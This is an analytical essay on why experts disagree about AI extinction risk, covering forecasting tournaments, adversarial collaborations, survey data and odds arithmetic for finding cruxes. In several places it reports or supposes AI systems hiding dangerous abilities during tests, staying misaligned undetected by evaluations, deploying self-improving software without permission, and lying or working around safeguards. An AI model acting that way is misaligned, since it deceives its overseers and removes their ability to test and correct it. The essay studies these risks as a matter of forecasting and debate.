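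Participants also disagreed about what such systems would want. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI system could wipe people out without hating them, as a side effect of using the planet's resources for something else.

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average self-rated well-being below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median chance that at least one would happen in each period.

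| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the last row that the camps give similar chances of severe harm over a thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the other camp. On this reading, much of the dispute is about when severe harm would happen. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% instead of 30%, because medians taken from different people needn't be consistent.)

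The similar totals are a real finding, but the two groups may fear different outcomes. The median forecast that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% for the concerned group and 0.02% for the skeptics. The skeptics were slightly more pessimistic about human misuse of AI causing a large drop in well-being by then, at 4% compared with 2%. Counting all such outcomes together makes the groups look closer than they are on any one of them. The strict definition of existential catastrophe doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the groups also differed on whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years at some point before 2100, with medians of 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. Nobody has shown that people can forecast a century ahead, let alone a thousand years.

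Economic growth looked like a promising way to test these long-term expectations. The median forecast for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among skeptics. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. This was the most informative question for the concerned group.

But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took explosive growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous systems were close. The concerned group was also split, with six members expecting lower risk and five expecting higher. Research on whether AI will cause such growth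 might therefore not help participants agree about catastrophe.

### What counts as evidence

The last explanation is that the camps have different general worldviews. Rosenberg and colleagues offer observations about this explanation but did not test it. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people could go on living safely alongside something much smarter, given that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

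The skeptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that events rarely follow anyone's theory. The concerned group put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments and less on past cases, because they expected AI to make the past a poor guide. This helps to explain why some conversations made no progress. A concerned participant who wanted to know which step of the argument was wrong might hear only that long-range predictions usually fail. A skeptic who asked how exactly AI would kill everyone might get a theory about goals.

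Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret the concerned group's greater trust in long arguments. One said it was a difference in worldview only if the group also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they did so only for AI, it might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so the concerned group would need longer arguments however its members usually reasoned. The first reader was unconvinced, saying that long arguments about the future are usually wrong regardless of who has to make them, and that people with excellent forecasting records had not found this one persuasive.

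The last point has some force, but less than it seems to. Most research on forecasting records covers events up to two years away. The organizers had also picked these superforecasters for their low estimates of AI risk, so it isn't surprising that they were hard to persuade. The suggestion about other subjects is more useful, because researchers could test it by asking the same 22 people to assess multi-step arguments about, say, nuclear war or economic history. If the concerned participants were no more trusting of those arguments than the skeptics were, the difference between the groups would be specific to AI.

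### Advice for a repeat

Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether a smaller group that worked well together, met in person and had research assistants would make more progress. It might, but some cheaper changes would make the results easier to interpret.

1. Add a comparison group that answers the same questions for the same eight weeks without talking to the other camp. Ask everyone to record a reason on the day they change an estimate. Otherwise, the effects of news and of persuasion are hard to separate.
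2. Recruit superforecasters who are worried, AI researchers who aren't, and some people between 1% and 10%. This would help to show whether a disagreement comes from people's views of AI or from their occupations.
3. Give both camps a reading list. Then have each person write the other side's case, mix these in with cases by real believers, and see whether that side can tell them apart. This is a harder test of understanding than a list of three arguments.
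4. Ask about dates and a range of outcomes in the first week. In 2023 these answers revealed that the camps agree about when powerful AI will arrive but not about what follows. Organizers who know this at the start can look for cruxes about that later period, such as how quickly robots improve or how widely people use the systems they build. Some of those questions won't resolve by 2030, which is a cost worth accepting for a few of them.
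5. Ask fewer questions and spend longer on each. Then take the best two or three and ask for the risk under every combination of answers. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations, which is manageable, and seven superforecasters in the *Conditional Trees* study managed sixteen.
6. Keep in touch with the participants. Most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030, when researchers can compare what people said would change their minds with what did.

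The answers may not show which camp to trust about 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025.

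## Other evidence on whether structured exercises change beliefs

Apart from the 2023 project, researchers have measured beliefs about AI risk around a tournament, a series of interviews and a public talk. Scientists in other fields have more experience with adversarial collaboration. Each of these studies lacks some feature of a good test, but they don't all lack the same ones.

### What a good test would measure

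A good test records each person's probabilities before the exercise, just after it, and again some months later. It also needs a randomly chosen comparison group, which the 2023 project lacked, to separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of the news.

Suppose 100 pairs like Vera and Otto start out 20 percentage points apart on average, and half of them spend a day looking for cruxes. Afterwards those pairs are 15 points apart and the others are 17 points apart, so the exercise accounts for only 2 of the 5 points by which the gap narrowed. If both groups are 16 points apart six months later, the effect didn't last. The comparison pairs should also spend a day talking about AI in their own way. Otherwise, the difference between the groups may come from the day of conversation rather than from looking for cruxes.

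Researchers also have to decide what counts as success, because people often confuse three outcomes:

- Agreement means that two people's answers have moved closer together, on a probability or on a decision.
- Mutual understanding means that each can state the other's view in a way the other accepts, or predict the other's answers.
- A commitment to update means that each has said what they would conclude from some future evidence.

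Any of these can happen without the others. Vera and Otto might split the difference because they are tired, without understanding each other. They might understand each other and still stay at 10% and 1%. Or they might write down which test results would change their minds, and nobody would know for years whether they meant it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction to lead the two groups to converge on good forecasts.

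Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and exchanged arguments with the other type later. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament. For questions about the years after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, so participants also had to predict what other experts and superforecasters would say. Prizes for written reasons gave people an incentive to share their best arguments.

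A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
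| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The two groups' estimates of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight. The tournament's working paper, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger 2023), reports that AI was also the risk they disagreed on most.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the discussions barely moved either group because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since a forecast about 2100 carries little risk of an embarrassing result. They point out that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely expected a catastrophe in 2060 would do the same. The worried participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. This is harder to dismiss, because the scoring rewarded them for getting those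 predictions right. It suggests that the groups both disagreed and misunderstood each other.

Fatigue may also have contributed to the persistent gap between experts and superforecasters, but it is probably not the main reason. Some participants said online that by the time the two groups met, they had been working for months and nobody had to post on the forum anymore. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. By one reader's account, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the 2023 project paid people by the hour and arranged regular calls, and most of the gap remained there too.

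The tournament had no comparison group either, though this matters less because beliefs changed so little. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some of the news that complicates the 2023 results could not have affected it.

The groups did agree that AI should get the largest share when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among different risks. A foundation with one more grant to make could therefore have followed either group's advice without knowing whose probability was right. In the closing survey, however, superforecasters would have given nuclear risk more of a $50 billion budget allocated from scratch.

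The closing survey also tested one possible crux. Superforecasters who answered it had a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. They gave 1% for extinction by then if AGI arrived by 2070. For AI experts, the figures were 2% and 6%. The condition reduces the ratio between the groups from about nine to six, so disagreement over when AGI will arrive explains only a small part of it. (The survey question didn't define extinction, so the comparison is rough.)

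Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median estimated chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the latter group was only five people. This would be a reason to trust lower estimates if skill at predicting people's forecasts carried over to predicting AI, but nobody knows whether it does. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other.

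### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
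| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Someone who initially trusted the two groups' views of AI progress equally should have favored the experts by 3.7 to 1 after the Olympiad result. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress.

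The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts were again further off. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

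The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but individual forecasters in both failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

The correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were also all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so accuracy did not favor either side on the long-term risks. This is not very surprising, because the question about the mathematics Olympiad tested people's views of how fast AI will improve, and the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at only 1% even if AGI arrived by 2070. A superforecaster who got the Olympiad badly wrong could accept that AI is moving faster than expected and still think extinction very unlikely.

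The check scored forecasts from 2022, so it can't show whether the surprise changed anyone's estimate of the risk. To find out, the institute would have to ask the same people again. A natural time would be 2030, when many more questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

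### Gates's interviews, half a year later

Five or six months after the interviews with AI researchers in early 2022, Vael Gates emailed the participants two yes-or-no questions. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about 12 people, said it had led them to do something new in their work.

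A response rate of 95% after half a year is excellent, and few studies of AI risk have any follow-up. But the first question was "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", and a "yes" could mean that someone became more worried or less, by any amount. Some participants may also have said yes to please a friendly interviewer, and nobody asked a similar group of researchers who hadn't been interviewed whether their beliefs had changed over the same period.

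The 15% who reported new actions are more interesting, because an action is more specific than an effect on beliefs. None of them had told Gates during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment research. What people say they'll do at the end of a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to what they do later, which is a reason to be cautious about any commitment to update. There were hints that the interviews had more lasting effects on researchers who were new to the subject, but Gates found this hard to tell.

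### Audiences at debates and talks

Public debates offer a cruder test. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in June 2023 on whether AI is an existential threat. The series polls the audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains support wins. These polls show only the net change. If 60 people in 100 agree with the motion beforehand and 57 agree afterwards, three people may have changed sides, or 30 may have stopped agreeing and 27 started. The polls also don't record a drop in someone's confidence from 90% to 55% if they still vote "yes". Supporters can also help their side win by voting against it in the first poll.

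*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* avoids the first problem by matching each person's two answers. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies continue largely unimpeded.

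The median answer among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. In their study, Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

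| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before, and moved up.)

A talk would plausibly have more effect on people who hadn't heard the arguments. But the pattern may be somewhat exaggerated, because the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds might have concluded that they hadn't known much beforehand. The apparent reversal among experts is based on two people.

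The news is unlikely to explain changes that took place in about an hour, but either the arguments or the occasion could have changed people's minds. The audience had chosen to come, and answered the same question again right after hearing a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure but argue that people really updated, because those whose estimates moved also tended to become more confident. However, a rousing speech with bad arguments can also make people more confident. By contrast, when Field randomly assigned people short texts, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

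A second evening with a skeptic as the main speaker would help. If the second audience moved down as far as the first moved up, the study would mostly have measured the effect of listening to one side for an hour. The organizers should also survey both audiences again a few months later.

The event raised the audience's average estimate, but it also created a difference of opinion between newcomers and people who knew the subject well. Before the event, people's estimates had no significant correlation with their familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, the newcomers were more worried.

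### The AI 2027 joint statement

The clearest written agreement between opposing camps concerns two texts from April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a rapid path to superintelligence, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two, and that people committed to one worldview have difficulty understanding another.

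They nevertheless published a joint statement with three of the authors of *AI 2027* that November. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, list eleven points on which all five agree. Several concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and cheaper. They agree, for example, that:

- AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, but not if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.
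- AI systems will probably match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, yet by the end of 2029 they might still be unable to book a flight reliably.
- Developers haven't solved alignment, and AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Independent auditors should check advanced systems, and governments should watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.

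Hardly anyone seems to have changed their views to reach this agreement. Some of those involved had met at a two-day workshop in July 2025 to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The statement therefore mostly records beliefs that the two camps already shared without knowing it. The one change it reports is that the three *AI 2027* authors had moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. They credit events and improvements to their forecasting model for this, rather than anything the other side told them.

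The first point on the list also shows how people can agree without changing their views. It describes what would follow if strong AGI arrived soon, and both camps can accept that while disagreeing completely about whether it will. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it will require a slow process of learning from the real world. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI can do AI research.

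The most useful point for Vera and Otto is that both camps expect AI systems to remain misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". This is much closer to Vera's view than to Otto's, though it doesn't quite contradict W, because an undetected flaw needn't lead to dangerous autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor still don't expect a catastrophe, because they think other ways of controlling AI will help to manage the effects. The *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists the claim that control is sufficient without alignment among six theses it rejects, and the joint statement leaves that dispute open. For these five people, what happens after testing misses a problem is therefore a more promising crux than W.

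In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. But by then it would be too late to help anyone prepare. One reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. Kapoor and colleagues don't answer this in the statement, though they say they are working together on measures that would show earlier which future is coming. Those measures may be more useful than the eleven points of agreement if they include numbers and dates.

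### What changes minds in other sciences

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of 29 scholars from 13 projects, suggests that adversarial collaborations rarely convert either side, even though the participants can usually run an experiment. Scholars who said that beliefs had changed reported either that both sides had shifted by similar amounts or that the other side had moved closer to their own view. None of the 29 said that the results fit the opponent's view better, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough.

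More often, the two sides learned when each theory holds. One team discovered that a drastic conflict with an existing model was partly due to how the team had chosen to analyze the data. This would count as mutual understanding in the list above, and it can be more valuable than a compromise between two numbers. An arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results so far hadn't justified doing so, since both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

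These scholars may not be typical. The survey went to 87 people, and everyone who answered came from a project that had reached publication or was close to it. People whose collaborations collapsed would probably have answered differently. Nobody recorded beliefs beforehand, so the answers depend on memory. Twenty-seven of the 29 would be willing to do it again, which shows that they valued the experience, but they could have valued it without changing their minds.

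A newer project did measure how confident each camp was. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), brought together researchers who disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. They tested whether the overestimate is larger when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models extracted and organized the two camps' claims, identified the central disagreements, and proposed initial experiments. The researchers refined these into two preregistered studies, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of participants' communities. The overestimate was larger when the group was also a local minority, and the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

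Mellers and colleagues point out that they didn't compare this process with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the result is little evidence of how much the language models helped. The experiments may account for most of the result. The dispute was narrow, the researchers had agreed on the test before anyone knew the answer, and they could finish it within the project.

Vera and Otto could do that for the claim that ended their double crux conversation, that AI systems able to recognize tests will hide dangerous abilities during them, though nobody can do it for extinction by 2100. They could use a language model to draft several experiments, then choose one together and ask someone they both trust to run it. One arbiter in the survey analyzed a project's data without knowing which condition was which, and the same precaution would suit an argument this heated. The scholars also recommended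 a written agreement at the start, almost like a contract, and one advised future participants to write down their "predictions, beliefs, conditional beliefs". Vera and Otto would record how each possible result would change their estimates of W and of catastrophe, and arrange for someone to ask for those estimates again once the result is in.

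## Telling a few cruxes from many small differences

The experiment on hidden abilities would do little to narrow Vera and Otto's disagreement if the claim it tests accounts for only a small part of it. Two people can disagree greatly about the risk because small differences on many claims add up.

Two hypotheses could explain a gap like theirs. The few-cruxes hypothesis is that most of the gap would close if both sides agreed on two or three particular claims. The diffuse hypothesis is that the gap is the sum of many modest differences in priors (what people believed before looking at the evidence), in how much they trust theoretical arguments, and in what they expect of companies and governments, and that no two or three of these differences make up most of it.

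### A large gap without a large crux

The two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. As odds:

0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

0.0012 / 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012

0.25 / 0.0012 ≈ 208

Independent considerations multiply the odds, so eight differences of a factor of 1.95 each would produce this ratio. A factor of two in odds separates 50% from 67%, a difference few people would call a serious dispute. The table splits the same gap into equal differences and shows how much would remain if the two camps settled three of them.

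| Number of equal differences | Size of each | Ratio of odds after settling three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 28 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 77 |

A reasonable cutoff for "most of the gap" is 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, which would leave a ratio of about 3. Three equal differences easily meet this cutoff, four come close, and eight fall far short.

A small difference can also look large to only one side. If the person at 20% adopted the other's view on one of the eight differences, their estimate would fall to about 11%, and they might well say they had found the crux. A similar concession by the person at 0.12% would raise their estimate to 0.23%, a change they would barely notice.

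### When the differences go together

This arithmetic assumes that all eight differences point the same way. If people took their positions on the eight considerations independently, most would lean toward worry on some and away from it on others, and the differences would partly cancel. Let σ be the standard deviation, across people, of one consideration's effect on log odds, and let ρ be the correlation between people's positions on any two of the n considerations. Then:

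variance of total log odds = n × σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Suppose σ corresponds to a factor of two, and the totals follow a bell curve. About 5% of randomly chosen pairs would differ by a factor of 208 or more if there were no correlation, and about 27% would if the correlation were only 0.3. The 2023 project recruited people from the two ends of the distribution, so we can't infer from its gap alone which case applies.

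The reason for the correlation matters more than its size. All eight positions may depend on how much someone trusts long theoretical arguments. That trust would then be the one crux behind the eight small ones, though an experiment probably wouldn't settle it. Or people may pick up all eight views from the same colleagues, in which case settling one would leave the other seven unchanged. Vera can check which explanation fits Otto by asking what he would think about the other seven if he changed his mind about the first.

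### Give both sides the same answer

In the first test, each person estimates the risk if a claim is true and if it is false. If the claim is a big crux, the ratio of their odds should be much lower in both cases than it is now.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether, by 2030, an AI would write software that is better at writing AI software, without anyone asking it to, and deploy it without permission. Pascal, a concerned participant, gave this a 75% chance, and Ash, a skeptic, gave it 10%.

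| | Pascal's risk estimate | Ash's risk estimate | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 9% | 0.1% | 99 |
| If it happens | 10% | 0.12% | 92 |
| If it doesn't | 6% | 0.098% | 65 |

Pascal and Ash disagree strongly about the event, but agreeing on the answer would close only 1% or 9% of their gap in log odds. Value of discrimination gives a higher figure, 22%, because it also counts percentage points, and Pascal's drop from 9% to 6% is large on that scale. Anyone who reports how much of a gap a question closes should say which scale they used.

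Testing claims one at a time can miss three real cruxes, because each might look only moderately important alone. This is another reason to ask people for their risk estimates under every combination of answers to the best two or three questions. If the ratio between two people's estimates is still around 30 when both accept the same three answers, the diffuse hypothesis is better supported. Without such estimates from the 2023 participants, the 5% narrowing from their best question for 2030 is evidence against a single near-term crux but doesn't rule out two or three long-term ones.

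### Swap one premise at a time

The second test needs a model from each person, even a very small one. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people put their own probabilities into each other's models and then ask whether they differ in the probabilities, in how much each claim matters, or in how the claims are correlated.

Take Flint, a skeptic, and Riley, a concerned participant, on whether METR or a similar group will find dangerous abilities by 2030:

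| | Flint | Riley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a "yes" | 1% | 55% |
| Risk after a "yes" | 1.30% | 35% |
| Risk after a "no" | 1.10% | 23.89% |
| Risk now | 1.10% | 30% |

If Flint adopted Riley's 55% for METR's findings and kept everything else, his estimate would rise to 1.21%. If he kept his own 1% and adopted Riley's two conditional estimates, it would rise to 24%. So their 54-point disagreement about METR's findings accounts for only 3% to 8% of their gap in log odds, depending on which swap comes first. The rest comes from their disagreement about how dangerous AI is whatever METR finds, which they would have to break into smaller questions before swapping estimates again.

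Premise chains seem to give the few-cruxes hypothesis more support. Three of Carlsmith's six premises account for 79% of the gap between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, compared with 50% if all six contributed equally. But the number of cruxes depends on how finely someone divides the argument. The single premise "Alignment is difficult" could easily contain five smaller disagreements. It therefore makes sense to keep splitting the large premises until each part is a claim that someone could investigate separately. A part that still accounts for most of the gap is a good candidate for a crux, but if the gap spreads across more parts with every split, there probably isn't one.

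People should also run the swaps in both models. Someone who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" may treat a government's handling of two crises as one question, while someone else treats it as two. Changing one number would then move the first person twice as far as the second.

### See whether survey answers move together

The third test is for groups. Researchers ask many people about many claims, along with their estimate of the risk, and compute the correlations between the answers. Principal component analysis summarizes these correlations by finding the combination of answers that varies most from person to person, then the one that varies second most, and so on. With 32 unrelated questions, the average component would explain about 3% of the variation. If every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.5, the largest component would explain about 52%.

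In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with 32 statements about their field. In an analysis of the answers and demographic data, the largest component explained 11.7% of the variation and ran roughly from enthusiasm about scaling up language models to doubt about it. The next three components explained 5.5%, 5.2% and 4.0%. The strongest correlation between questions on different subjects was 0.43, and Michael and colleagues warn that these researchers do not divide cleanly into camps.

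That is only weak evidence for the diffuse hypothesis, because the survey also covered topics such as peer review and carbon footprints. Answers to the questions about AGI were more closely related. Of the respondents who thought AGI should be a significant priority for the field, 74% also thought recent work was a significant step toward it, compared with 37% of the others.

The question about catastrophe behaved differently. About 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This answer was less closely tied to the component about fast progress than to one for pessimism about deep learning, along with the belief that most NLP research is scientifically dubious. Some of these people may fear AI because they expect it to work badly, which is nearly the opposite of Vera's reason. People who share a risk estimate don't necessarily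 share the cruxes behind it. (The survey predates ChatGPT and reached about 5% of eligible researchers, so the percentages are dated and may never have been representative.)

Field found two clusters of AI experts, those who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent. But the diagram of these clusters includes any correlation of at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only 6% of the variation in another. Answers about whether AI systems might deserve moral concern were almost unrelated to the rest. The sharpest contrast involved a policy preference, when people wanted AGI. On a scale of 1 to 5, those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. The preference could have shaped the belief about turning AI off, or the reverse.

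In answers from 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risk, those who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but the correlation was only −0.25. It might be stronger in a wider group, since this one had few skeptics and a median estimate of 25%. Timelines seemed to matter more for how people would allocate resources. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward putting more into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward putting in less. So a claim can be a crux for how to allocate resources even if it has little bearing on people's estimates of the risk.

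None of these surveys asked the same people about timelines, the difficulty of alignment and their estimate of the risk. A survey that did would be cheap to run, but it couldn't show how someone's other answers would change if they changed their mind about one.

### Four drivers, or a dozen

The best case for a few cruxes comes from Rosenberg and colleagues, who name four key drivers of the disagreement:

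- how long it will take AI to far exceed people in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

If these four contributed equally, each would account for a factor of 3.8, and settling three would nearly meet the 80% standard. But the four are themselves made up of smaller disagreements. On timelines alone, the skeptics doubted the progress of robotics and also argued that AI needs new breakthroughs, that development always takes longer than planned, and that people adopt new technology slowly. Concerned participants replied that existing methods may be enough, that AI will speed up its own development, and that a system could act through people or computers without needing robots. A skeptic could concede the point about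 robotics and keep every other doubt.

The participant called Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some fellow skeptics would find that high. By the end of the project, no skeptic put the chance of existential catastrophe above 2%. So Gus's low estimate must come mostly from other doubts, such as whether anyone will build such a system this century or whether it would succeed.

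Trust is harder still to turn into a crux. Nine skeptics considered whether they would change their risk estimates if leading alignment researchers halved their own, and seven would not have. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". A difference like that affects how someone interprets all later evidence. It also supports Lewis's criticism of double crux, that considered views usually rest on many things.

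I would put more weight on the diffuse hypothesis for groups like the 2023 camps, with the four drivers as useful headings.

The four are a good place to start a conversation, but two people should apply the tests above before treating one of them as their crux.

### Cotra on priors

In *Science and speculation* (May 2026), Ajeya Cotra gives a reason to stop hoping that discussion will close the gap: "We're never going to agree on subtle questions of priors." She compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that people with different biases can accept the verdict. This makes science slow, and Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, roughly 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. But science lets people agree on evidence strong enough to overwhelm their priors.

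For example, suppose the camps with medians of 20% and 0.12% both see evidence that they agree is 100 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their estimates rise to 96% and 11%. The ratio of their odds is still 208, so by that measure they haven't converged, but both are now above the 5% at which Vera and Otto would support a pause. Starting from the original medians, evidence about 44 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming would bring the skeptics up to that threshold, and evidence about five times as likely if it isn't would bring the concerned camp below it.

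Cotra thinks there is a real chance of a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards in time. Researchers have already seen thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. She also worries that the evidence will arrive too late. A METR trial found that early 2025 AI tools slowed programmers down, but when METR tried to study late 2025 tools, participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. She doesn't say how large the chance of consensus is, and a reader asked her about it.

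Her argument depends on people agreeing about what the evidence means. The 2023 participants, for example, couldn't agree on whether explosive economic growth would be good or bad news.

### What to watch for as evidence arrives

If there are a few cruxes, settling one should bring people who disagreed about it much closer together, while pairs who already agreed about it should stay about as far apart as before. If there are many small differences instead, each piece of news should move both sides' odds in the same direction by similar factors, and the ratio of their odds should shrink slowly or not at all.

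Cotra recalls that people used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision. All of that has now happened, and people still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. This suggests that those questions were not cruxes, but nobody seems to have recorded the same people's estimates throughout, so some individuals' estimates may have changed a lot.

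### Acting on the answer

When one claim passes the tests, the two people should pursue it by writing down the question, agreeing on what each answer would mean, and spending their time and money on answering it. They should be ready to drop the claim if they come to agree on the answer and the gap between their views remains.

When no claim qualifies as a crux, the two people should publish a profile of their differences. This table lists each disputed claim, both people's numbers, and the factor the claim contributes to the gap, along with any part of the gap that remains unexplained. Calling the largest entry "the crux" would mislead readers if it accounts for only a tenth of the gap.

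They can then look for decisions that both accept. Suppose, as before, that a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units. A safety measure that halves the risk is worth up to 10 units to someone who puts the risk at 20%, and up to 0.06 units to someone who puts it at 0.12%. Both should support the measure if it costs less than 0.06 units, even if they still disagree about the risk. One skeptic went much further, telling Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying call for the same policy response.

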